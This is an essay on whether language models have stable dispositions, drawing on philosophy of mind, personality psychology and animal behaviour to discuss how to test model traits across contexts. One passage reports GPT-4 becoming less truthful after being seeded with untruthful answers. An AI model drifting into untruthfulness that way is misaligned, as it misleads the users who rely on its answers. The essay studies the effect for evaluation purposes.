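On the pattern view, attributing a disposition to a system describes only its actual and potential behaviour. Schwitzgebel defends a related view of belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, on which conscious experience counts as well as behaviour, but the system's architecture does not. On his account, a system with the right behaviour but no experience would be a borderline case of a believer. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call accounts that include dispositions to have conscious experiences "wide" and those that leave them out "narrow".

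If the pattern view is right, behaving consistently across contexts comes close to being the disposition. The only remaining uncertainty is about untested cases, and a larger and more varied test reduces it. Response bias is not a deep problem on this view. A model that agrees with every item on a questionnaire does have a disposition to agree with questionnaire items, and further tests would show that it lacks the wider pattern of agreeableness.

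The drawback of the pattern view is that the trait no longer explains much. Molière made fun of a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that a model gives cautious answers because it is cautious is the same sort of explanation if "cautious" only means that it gives such answers. The first premise of the argument from consistency was about something lasting that explains the behaviour, but on the pattern view, whatever explains the behaviour is not part of the disposition.

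Interpretationism is the view that for a system to have certain beliefs and desires is just for an observer to be able to predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes this definition from Goldstein and Lederman (2025). This is a theory of beliefs and desires, so applying it to traits takes a further step. One might say, for example, that an honest system acts as if it wanted to avoid misleading people.

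Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the idea with Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on a language model together with stored memories and plans. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what they would like to do there, and their answers shaped the party. Little besides the goal connects these conversations. An interpretationist can conclude from this behaviour that the character wanted a party, without knowing how the system works.

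Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view very simple creatures could have such states, even without consciousness or intelligence. Critics worry that the view applies too widely, since even a thermometer behaves as if it wanted to display the temperature. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett answer that attributing such states to a system is justified only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and for a thermometer it doesn't.

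An interpretationist would look for behaviour that changes when there is a reason to change and otherwise stays the same, so uniform behaviour is weak evidence of a trait and can even count against it. If a user asks about putting all their savings into one company and then mentions a pension that covers every expense, an agent that cared about the user's welfare would relax its advice. A model that repeated its warning word for word would be more consistent on the surface but harder to interpret as cautious, since the repetition suggests a fixed response to the word "savings". Changes caused by rewording also count against attributing caution to the model, because a rational agent has no reason to change its advice when only the phrasing differs.

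On the causal view, a disposition is an underlying property that produces behaviour, as a certain kind of molecular bonding makes a glass break. According to representationalism, the corresponding theory of belief, a system has beliefs only if it has internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in producing action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism.

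Consistent behaviour across contexts is evidence that a model has a disposition, but it falls well short of proof. A model's warnings about investments could come from disclaimers it learned in financial text, and its warnings about medicines from examples in post-training. The model would then look uniformly cautious without any single property causing the behaviour. Different systems can also have the same disposition for different reasons, just as some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular and others because the forces between their molecules are weak. Two models that pass the same test of caution may therefore work differently inside, and researchers have to examine or alter their internal workings to find out what produces the behaviour.

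Behavioural evidence still matters on the causal view. Researchers often look for beliefs inside a model with a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether, say, a statement is true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial while privately doubting it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does. If Friedman and Duede are right, someone who holds the causal view needs tests across contexts as much as anyone else, and needs other evidence too.

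The second premise is therefore easiest to defend on the pattern view, where it is also least informative. Which view a tester needs depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot will keep warning its customers about investments needs only to know the pattern. To predict what the same chatbot will do in a situation unlike any in the tests, it helps a great deal to know whether the warnings have one cause or several, because several causes may lead to different behaviour there.

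### A behavioural definition for language models

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave the pattern view a mathematical form, apparently the first worked out for language models. They describe behaviour as a list of contexts and responses, ⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩. A trait measure m turns such a list into a score:

s = m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩)

A trait is a particular score, s, on a particular measure. For truthfulness, the score might be the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. The score varies from one sample to the next because the tester draws the contexts from some distribution, and the model's responses may also vary. The model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation of its scores from s is small. A character is a collection of traits, and a model acts as a consistent character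 on a distribution of inputs if it consistently exhibits all of those traits there.

Unlike repeatability, this definition does not depend on comparing a system with others. If every model hedged equally, each would still have the tendency to hedge. The definition also ties a trait to a range of inputs, so a model is truthful on certain questions rather than truthful in general.

In their first experiment, Ward and colleagues asked several OpenAI models 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people, and repeated the full set 100 times. GPT-4 was the least hostile model and also the most consistent. Some of that consistency may be a statistical effect of its low hostility, because percentages have less room to vary near zero. If a model had an independent 5 per cent chance of giving a hostile answer to each question, its percentage of hostile answers would have a standard deviation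 of about 2 points across repetitions, compared with 5 points if the chance were 50 per cent.

The definition has a related weakness. A model that in effect tossed a coin for each answer would score near 50 per cent every time, and nearer still on a longer test. It would therefore meet the definition by consistently exhibiting the trait of scoring 50 per cent. So would a model that firmly gives hostile answers to half the questions and friendly answers to the other half, although only this second model has settled tendencies. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat the same question and check whether the answer changes.

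Ward and colleagues treat intentions as traits too. Roughly, a model intends an outcome if it changes its response once something else guarantees that outcome. For example, if GPT-4 tells a user who reports a heart attack to call an ambulance, but recommends aspirin if an ambulance is already on its way, then it intended the user to call one. Their account is close to interpretationism, since the evidence for an intention is a change in behaviour that makes sense given a goal. On multiple-choice questions of this sort, GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly for helpful intentions. No model consistently intended unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get the user that person's job.

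Other experiments examined how a trait develops during a conversation. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if the distribution of scores stays the same from one stretch of the conversation to the next, and reflective if the model's expected score matches its score in the preceding stretch. They started a conversation with ten questions and ready-made answers, some harmful and some harmless, and then let the model continue. GPT-4's harmfulness was approximately stationary, while an older model, davinci, followed the answers it had been given. After long runs of untruthful answers, however, only GPT-4 became less truthful. Ward and colleagues suggest that it was the only model capable enough to pick up the pattern.

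A reflective trait is a good example of a mimic. GPT-4 gave untruthful answers because of the earlier text in the conversation, and a tester who saw only the later part could easily have concluded that the model had a disposition to lie. Its lasting disposition was to continue as the conversation had begun.

These models are now old, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions give a narrow view of behaviour. They also grant that their results are evidence of belief or intention in a meaningful sense only if one accepts the behavioural measure.

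### Tendencies that come from training

Developers deliberately train many tendencies into their models. If a company has spent months reinforcing careful answers, one might object that the caution is the company's and that the model merely displays it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines similar debunking arguments against the idea that language models have minds at all.

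The usual reply is that a disposition can exist whatever its origin. Retrievers fetch because breeders chose parents that were good at bringing back shot birds, but a retriever that brings back a stick still has a disposition to fetch. Likewise, a guide dog trained to stop at kerbs has a disposition to stop at them.

Lewis's principle about duplicates supports the reply. Two models with exactly the same weights will give the same responses with the same probabilities under the same conditions, even if one came out of post-training and the other arose by an extremely unlikely accident.

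Some philosophers reject the principle. A key can lose its disposition to open a particular front door when someone changes the lock, though the key itself stays the same, and Jennifer McKitrick argues that vulnerability and visibility also depend on a thing's surroundings. But in these examples the disposition depends on the object's present surroundings, not on how the object came to be as it is, so the reply to the objection from training still holds.

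Training can affect which disposition a model has. If post-training reinforced warnings only in conversations about money and medicine, the model may have learned to give those warnings and little else, and "cautious" would be too broad a description. If it learned the expected answers to a well-known questionnaire, it has a disposition to give those answers, but not necessarily the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. Researchers can find out which disposition a model has by testing it on new tasks, far from anything the developer is likely to have trained for.

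The objection might also be about responsibility, if "its own" means that the model deserves the credit or the blame. Whether a model is responsible is a separate question from whether it has a disposition. A breeder who produces vicious dogs may well be to blame when one of them bites, but only because the dog was disposed to bite.

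## What kind of consistency counts

The converse inference is that if behaviour varies, there is no disposition behind it. Psychologists argued about this inference in the case of people for much of the twentieth century. Most people are sure that their friends have characters, yet researchers who followed people across situations found that their behaviour varied a great deal. Whether this variation is evidence against character depends on what kind of consistency a disposition should produce.

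An agent might behave the same way in every situation. It might change its behaviour between situations but keep its rank relative to other agents, which is called rank-order consistency. Or it might have an if-then profile, a stable pattern of behaving one way in one kind of situation and another way in a different kind. The table uses three imaginary AI assistants to show how one kind of consistency can occur without another. Each cell gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant warned the user about a risk, in the first and second rounds of testing.

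| Assistant | Investing savings | Taking medicines | Deleting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| B | 95, 75 | 70, 90 | 80, 70 |
| C | 20, 20 | 60, 60 | 20, 20 |

Assistant A behaves the same way on every subject, but its rank changes from second on savings and files to last on medicines. Assistant B always warns most often, although its rate varies with no repeating pattern. Assistant C changes both its behaviour and its rank with the subject, but it does so identically in both rounds. It usually gives a warning when the conversation is about medicine and seldom does otherwise. A tester who reported only that C was inconsistent would miss how predictable it is.

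### The search for consistent people

For decades psychologists looked mainly for rank-order consistency. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, trace this focus to a simple model of traits, in which a more conscientious person behaves more conscientiously than others in every situation. If the model is right, people should keep roughly the same order in every situation, which researchers can check by correlating people's scores in one situation with their scores in another.

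A very large early study by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928) examined honesty and deception in schoolchildren. The philosopher John Doris describes it in *Character and Consistency* (2002). Children who were honest on one occasion were often dishonest on another, even when the two situations were quite similar. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is "a function of the situation" and not an inner entity.

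A year later Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He collected daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time each boy talked at the table. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. If the scores follow a bell curve, a boy who was more outgoing than most in one situation would be more outgoing than most in another about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

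Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence on whether people behave consistently across situations in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between a personality test and behaviour, seldom rose above about 0.3, or 0.4 at most. At 0.3, a person who is above the median in one situation has about a 60 per cent chance of being above it in another. Mischel called the idea of traits as broad dispositions "untenable". Many psychologists took him to mean that personality hardly matters and that situations determine nearly all behaviour, but he later denied meaning this.

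A correlation of 0.3 is not much smaller than the measured effects of situations on behaviour. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of well-known experiments on how situations affect behaviour into correlations and found values between about 0.3 and 0.4. Even Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most participants gave a screaming victim what they believed were severe electric shocks, produced a value of around 0.4.

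### Averaging over occasions

Seymour Epstein's reply to Mischel was that psychologists had been asking too much of single acts. Someone may be curt at lunch because of a headache. If a researcher averages each person's behaviour over many occasions, accidents like this tend to cancel out, and the averages are much more consistent than the acts. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If the correlation between single occasions is r, the expected correlation between averages of k occasions is

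rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from how averaging affects variance. Suppose that scores on single occasions have a total variance of 1 and that scores from different occasions correlate at r. Lasting differences between people then account for r of the variance, and fluctuation accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging over k occasions divides the variance from fluctuation by k but does not change the variance from lasting differences. Lasting differences therefore account for r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variance in the averaged scores, which is the same formula rearranged.

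If single occasions correlate at 0.2 with each other, averages over 20 occasions correlate at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or 0.83. Newcomb's figure of 0.14 implies a correlation of 0.77 between the boys' averages over his 21 situations and their averages over another 21 similar ones. So the data that shocked him would support a fairly reliable ranking of the boys by how outgoing they were overall.

Averaging can't create consistency where there is none, since a correlation of 0 stays at 0 however many observations are averaged. It also removes only fluctuations that are independent of one another. If the same system prompt affects all 20 of a chatbot's conversations, its effect will remain in the average.

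Averages also predict other averages much better than they predict single acts. In the example with r = 0.2, a person's average over 20 occasions correlates at only 0.41 with what they do on the next one, and more observations could not raise this above 0.45. Epstein and Mischel could therefore both be right. A company responsible for a million conversations can rely on a model's average tendency to warn people. The low correlation matters more to someone about to give the model access to their files, because they are concerned with a single occasion.

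In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in their everyday lives, about 84 per person. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be highly consistent. Some people were also more consistent than others, and those whose responses agreed across one pair of situations tended to have responses that agreed across other pairs too.

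William Fleeson defines a trait as a distribution of momentary states, which makes variation part of the trait. An extravert is sometimes quiet and an introvert sometimes talkative, but their distributions have different centres. Suppose that an extravert's outgoingness averages 5 on a seven-point scale and an introvert's averages 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a researcher picks one moment at random from each person's life, the introvert will be more outgoing about 32 per cent of the time. If the researcher compares averages of 20 moments, this happens about 2 per cent of the time. Whole Trait Theory, which Fleeson later developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, attributes the variation to changes in people's goals, beliefs and feelings.

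### If-then profiles

Mischel accepted that averages are useful but thought they discard the most interesting part of the data. He and Shoda compared averaging to studying only the climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it explains little about the processes that change the weather from day to day. Similarly, two people could have the same average aggression even if one is aggressive towards subordinates and charming to superiors, while the other does the reverse.

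Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns in a study published in 1994, again at a summer camp, this time a residential treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems. Earlier researchers had usually sorted situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. The team instead asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions in their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they chose five situations: another child teases or provokes the child, another child makes a friendly approach, an adult gives praise, an adult gives a warning, or an adult imposes time out. Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

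As in the older studies, a child's rank for aggression in one situation poorly predicted the child's rank in another. But the team also tested whether each child's pattern of variation across situations repeated over time. They first scored each child relative to how the children typically behaved in each situation, which removed effects such as most children being more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then built two profiles of each child across the five situations, using separate sets of occasions, and correlated them. If the remaining variation were only noise, these correlations would average about zero.

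The correlation between each child's two profiles averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child, whose two profiles correlated at 0.89, was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Another child was most aggressive when others were friendly.

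Most of these figures are modest, and Mischel grants that much of the variation between situations is random. Children in treatment for aggression may also have unusually marked patterns. Even so, the study is strong evidence against the converse inference as it stands, because the children whose rank shifted between situations had lasting tendencies. The inference can still support the narrower conclusion that a broad word such as "aggressive" poorly predicts what a particular child will do next.

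People's impressions of their own consistency may depend on their if-then profiles. In a study of 63 college students, those who considered themselves consistently conscientious did not keep their rank across situations any better than the rest. But their profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the profiles of students who considered themselves inconsistent had almost no stability.

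Mischel and Shoda warn that a profile will look unstable if the researcher sorts situations by features that mean nothing to the people in them. Someone testing a language model could make the same mistake by sorting conversations into money, medicine and computing when the model's behaviour depends on whether the user sounds upset. This risk is more than theoretical, because Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures moved models away from their usual persona.

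### Doris's case against broad traits

Doris draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same history. He attributes to many philosophers and psychologists a view he calls globalism, which holds that a trait such as compassion shows reliably in behaviour across widely varying situations, including some that make compassion difficult. To count as reliable, the behaviour only has to be markedly more probable than chance. He argues that if most people had traits of this kind, systematic observation would reveal the consistency, but it has not done so.

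Much of his evidence comes from experiments on helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes one in which 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone who dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not found one. In another, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. A third experiment, described in the encyclopedia's *Moral Psychology* entry, found that 63 per cent of unhurried passers-by helped a person in apparent distress, compared with 10 per cent of those in a hurry.

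Doris emphasises how little it took to make the difference, because he thinks a compassionate person would help without first finding a dime. He argues that people typically lack broad traits, though he is often accused of claiming that traits do not exist. He accepts "local" traits, which are tied to narrow kinds of situation, so someone may help repeatedly in one setting and never in another that looks much like it.

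Some critics attack the experiments. Other researchers had trouble replicating the dime study, although further work on mood and helping has found a similar pattern. A study of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries found that at least one bystander stepped in 91 per cent of the time. Most bystanders did not, however, since an average of about 16 were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

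Another reply is that a competing disposition masked the relevant one. Milgram's participants may have been compassionate but even more obedient, and the people who sat beside an unresponsive stranger may have been afraid of embarrassing themselves. Doris admits that this is possible, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever calls a person friendly despite repeated failures to act that way. That seems a sensible rule for AI systems too, since a tester who can always say a trait was masked can attribute any trait to any model.

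Defenders of Aristotle often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. This may save their ethical theory, but they still concede Doris's point about most people. According to a review of *Character and Moral Psychology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Christian Miller agrees that the traditional virtues and vices are largely absent but argues that people do have broad traits that produce consistent behaviour across situations. He considers these traits mixed, too good to be vices and not good enough to be virtues.

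The experiments compared groups of people in different conditions, so they could measure changes in the average but not in rank. The 7 per cent who helped despite the passive stranger might be the people who would have been quickest to help when alone. If so, people kept their order even though the average changed, as the fruit flies did when the temperature rose.

Rank-order consistency is not enough to show that a person is compassionate, however. Someone who helps one injured person in ten is not compassionate just because the neighbours help one in twenty. Likewise, a chatbot that misleads a third of its users isn't honest, even if every rival misleads half of theirs. Rank-order consistency can support the claim that one model is more honest than another, but to count as honest, a model must behave honestly often enough, including in situations that encourage dishonesty.

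Doris and Mischel disagree less about the data than about how to interpret it. A collection of Doris's local traits can describe the same behaviour as one of Mischel's if-then profiles. Mischel adds that an organised system of beliefs, goals and feelings produces the whole pattern, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his model doesn't by itself imply that anyone has broad traits.

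### When the situation dictates the act

Almost every driver, cautious or daring, stops at a red light. A yellow light leaves more of the decision to the driver, so the driver's choice reveals more about them. Psychologists describe this difference in terms of situational strength. In a strong situation, everyone understands what to do and has good reason to do it, so differences between people have little effect on their behaviour.

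School examinations can be strong situations. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on tests that May carried out with 245 pupils in Manhattan. When teachers watched closely, 3 per cent cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the pupils who were inclined to cheat did so. The good behaviour of the other 97 per cent under supervision is therefore very little evidence of their honesty. Similarly, in the camp study, only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, so the children differed too little for their profiles of physical aggression to be computed.

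Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it is unfavourable enough to a behaviour that the person's disposition explains the behaviour better than the situation does. He holds that evidence for a trait must include some diagnostic situations. For example, even if a student doesn't cheat in a hundred exams with the teacher watching, evidence of the student's honesty would still have to include a situation such as an exam with the teacher out of the room.

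AI assistants generally refuse certain requests. Suppose that every major assistant refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. A tester could give one of them a thousand versions of this request, be refused every time, and still know almost nothing about how it differs from its competitors or whether it is cautious about anything else.

The comparison with traffic is imperfect, because a traffic light is outside the driver, while training may have put the rule against nerve gas into the model's weights. In that case the refusals show a disposition, though a narrow one that a measure of repeatability would not detect because all the assistants share it. But if a separate filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, the refusals are not evidence about the model.

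To find out whether one assistant is more cautious than another, a tester needs requests that a cautious assistant might refuse and a less cautious one might answer, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, which could come from a worried parent or from someone who means harm. If the assistants respond differently to many requests of this kind, and the same one is usually more cautious, that is much better evidence of a difference in caution than any number of requests that both refuse.

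### Flexibility or instability

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, applied Fleeson's approach to language models. They used prompts to make a model high or low in one Big Five trait at a time, for instance by describing it as kind and cooperative or as critical and hostile. Each prompted agent then talked to a neutral agent in four settings. In the first, it answered casual questions about itself. In the second, it demanded a refund from a seller. In the third, the two agents began with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on one to save from a museum fire. In the fourth, the prompted agent responded to someone in distress.

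The agents' choice of words hardly changed across the four settings. Those with the agreeable prompt scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in each, and those with the disagreeable prompt scored 4.6 or 4.7. But when a language model rated the agents' personalities from the whole conversation, the differences between high and low versions were clearer in the casual chat and the museum task than in the refund dispute and the conversation about distress.

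What the agents did also depended on the setting:

| Prompted trait | Agreement in the refund dispute (high / low version) | Agreement in the museum task (high / low version) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

Agreeable agents reached agreement more often than disagreeable ones in both tasks, so they kept their rank even though the rates differed widely between the tasks. In the refund dispute, agreeable agents gave up more than 40 per cent of their original demand by the end, while disagreeable agents stayed below 10 per cent for most of the conversation. But extraverted and neurotic agents did worse than their opposites in the dispute and better in the museum task.

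Han and colleagues favour reading such variation as a flexible response to context, like that of people, rather than as inconsistency. They describe the changes as coherent adjustments to the goals and emotions of each task, but say more work is needed to show that the changes are useful in the way human ones are. The results for agreeableness fit this reading well, but the reversals are much weaker evidence for it. Every agreement rate in the study is a multiple of 10 per cent, so each may come from as few as ten conversations. If so, a single conversation would account for each reversal in the refund dispute. The study also didn't test whether the profiles recur. Since a prompt supplied every personality, the results concern how a model plays an assigned character, which may differ from how it behaves without one.

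A retest like the one at the summer camp would help to distinguish flexibility from instability. The tester would run every situation again with fresh instances and correlate the new profile with the old one. This is far easier with a model than with a child, who remembers the earlier situations. If profiles from single runs correlate at only 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averages of 20 runs per situation should correlate at 0.83, as long as the runs are independent. It would be good evidence of instability if a profile still failed to recur after that much averaging, or recurred only when the tester kept the exact wording.

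The tester should also subtract the effect a situation has on every agent. If all the agents became tenser in the refund dispute, the shared increase is an effect of the dispute. Predicting the model's behaviour in new situations before running them would help too, because an if-then profile with enough conditions can be made to fit any results after the fact.

A profile can pass all these tests without being flexible in Han and colleagues' sense. A model with a fixed response to the word "savings", for example, has a perfectly stable if-then profile. To show that a model is responding to the risk rather than the word, the tester has to mention a pension and see whether the advice becomes less cautious, then remove the pension and see whether the warning returns.

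## Which thing has the disposition

A tester who retests a model with fresh instances assumes that the new instances are the same individual as the old ones. Biologists seldom have to worry about this, because a cricket is one body with one history and they can tag it. A language model can run in thousands of conversations at once, under different instructions and on different computers, so testers have to decide what counts as the individual before they can say that it behaves consistently.

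### Four candidates

The disposition could belong to the weights, the weights in a particular persona, a single instance, or the finished product. Each choice changes what counts as measuring the same individual again.

| Candidate | What has to stay the same | What the tester can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version of the weights | Instructions, persona, conversation and task |
| Weights in one persona | The version and the persona | Conversation and task |
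| Instance | The version and the conversation so far | What comes next in the conversation |
| Product | Everything the company supplies, including the system prompt and filters | Users and their requests |

If the weights have the disposition, each new instance provides another measurement of it. Testing does not usually change the weights, whereas an anemone repeatedly tested with a syringe may get used to it. But a tester who always uses the same system prompt has measured the weights only under that prompt. Companies also replace a product's weights without changing its name, so a retest a month later may test different weights.

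To measure a persona again, the tester has to bring it back in a fresh instance and check that the model stays in it. Lu and colleagues found that models can drift out of their usual persona during a conversation, so repeating the prompt is not enough.

An instance is harder to measure twice, because each test adds to the conversation. Testers can get around this by copying the conversation at a chosen point and giving each copy a different test, which no biologist can do with an organism. The copies share the same history, so the results describe one instance at one moment. To find out whether a tendency lasts, testers have to repeat the procedure later in the conversation.

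A tester measures a product by using it as a customer would, with every filter in place. As a product, the bank's chatbot from the earlier example has no disposition to warn people about investments, but its weights may have one.

Someone interested only in dispositions therefore doesn't have to pick one correct candidate. But it is a mistake to measure one candidate and draw a conclusion about another, for example by testing a product and calling the weights cautious.

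### What people talk to

Deciding which of these things might have a mind is harder. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks what is on the other end of a conversation with a chatbot. He attributes only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to it. These meet the interpretationist's test for beliefs and desires, but he doesn't claim they are genuine, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some.

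Chalmers rejects the model, meaning the mathematical function that its weights define, partly because it is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation. He also notes that the same model behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one computer may handle a user's first message while a computer in another state handles the next, and each handles many conversations at once. A "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, avoids these problems. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

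He therefore settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation up to that point from the previous step. The conversation serves as the thread's memory, so the thread continues even if the computer or the model changes.

His point about wildly different behaviour is a good reason not to attribute a single coherent set of beliefs and desires to the weights, but a weaker reason to deny that they have stable dispositions. Weights that reliably produce a kind assistant under one prompt and a villain under another are disposed to behave in a particular way under each prompt, even if the combination would be odd in a person.

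Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that threads are unified entities. He notes that a developer could alternate between two models at every token, and expects the text would still be coherent. He also mentions that GPT-5 automatically routes messages to different internal models. This routing matters to testers whatever they think of threads. If a product sends easy questions to one model and hard questions to another, it may look like one system that is more cautious about hard questions when it is really two systems that differ in caution.

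In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) prefer the virtual instance to the thread because of how models process text. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but not the stored results, so it would have to compute its own and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. When the same model continues on a different computer, it can recompute nearly the same results, so they think the instance can survive the move.

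Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If a helpful assistant gradually turns into a character that claims to be conscious, the conversation contained two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a given persona, in any conversation where it appears. They compare this view to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of Chanda, an uploaded engineer, at the same time and wipe his memory every day. The copies know nothing of one another, but they share his skills, temperament and values, and it seems natural to call all of them Chanda.

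Beckmann and Butlin treat all three views as serious candidates and don't choose between them. The model-persona view fits the argument from consistency best, because it picks out something that recurs across conversations. But it depends on the unproven claim that personas occupy separate regions of a model's internal activity rather than shading into one another. Beckmann and Butlin find the evidence strongest for the default Assistant, which tends to stay in place until a conversation pushes the model away from it.

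If the boundaries are blurred, the tester has to decide how far a model may drift before a conversation no longer counts as a measurement of the persona. That decision can settle the result in advance, because discarding every conversation in which the Assistant stops behaving like the Assistant guarantees that it will appear perfectly consistent.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead treats the character as a product of the interaction between the user and the model, much as two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons* sustain their characters together. To measure such a character again, a tester would need the same user, or someone who played the user's part in the same way.

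### Identical fish that behave differently

Instances that run on the same weights are rather like clones, and biologists have tested whether clones have personalities. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are genetically identical to their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017), the researchers took newborn mollies from a single clonal line and raised each one alone, at the same temperature and with unlimited food. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers filmed each one four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

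Differences among individual fish accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation, even though the fish had no genetic differences and hardly any differences in upbringing, so repeatability should have been close to zero. Fish that had spent their first week or first four weeks in a group showed about as much individuality.

In May 2026, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf published an *Author Correction* because they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. In the new analysis, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main findings did not change.

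A follow-up, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues, 2022), looked for when the differences began. The team photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day of life, the hour-to-hour repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65. Behaviour on that day predicted behaviour ten weeks later, and the differences between the fish grew over time. Possible causes include chance events before birth and effects of the mother, although the team couldn't rule out small differences in the fish's experiences in their first hours.

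Other species may not show as much individuality without genetic differences. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) compared ordinary crickets with crickets so inbred that those within a line were almost genetically identical. Repeatability was 0.41 in the ordinary crickets and 0.15 in the inbred ones. Even so, two of the five inbred lines had about half as much variance among individuals as the ordinary crickets.

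Sweep and colleagues break repeatability down by its sources:

R = (V_G + V_PE) / (V_G + V_PE + V_TE + V_e)

V_G is the variance due to genes, V_PE the variance due to lasting effects of the environment, V_TE the variance due to temporary conditions, and V_e the variance due to measurement error. If weights correspond to genes, V_G is zero among instances of one model. Any lasting differences between the instances must then come from the equivalent of lasting environmental effects, and the obvious candidate is the text each instance has accumulated.

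Two fresh instances with the same weights and prompt have no such differences yet. Apart from tiny rounding errors in the hardware, they compute the same probabilities for the first token, so they lack the individuality that the mollies had on their first day. But once sampling has given them different first sentences, each continues from its own text, and a chance difference can persist or grow.

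A simple model shows how much individuality this could produce. Suppose an instance makes a long series of decisions and tends to repeat what it did before. If c of its first n decisions were cautious, the probability that the next one is cautious is

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

Every instance therefore starts with a 50 per cent chance of a cautious decision. If the first decision is cautious, the chance rises to 67 per cent for the second, and if that is cautious too, to 75 per cent for the third. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run each instance settles at its own rate of caution, and every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Scoring a cautious decision as 1 and any other as 0, the variance among instances is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Repeatability is then

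R = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3

That is close to the figure for the mollies, though all the instances had the same weights and prompt. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but some imitate their own earlier behaviour. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 became less truthful after a long run of untruthful answers.

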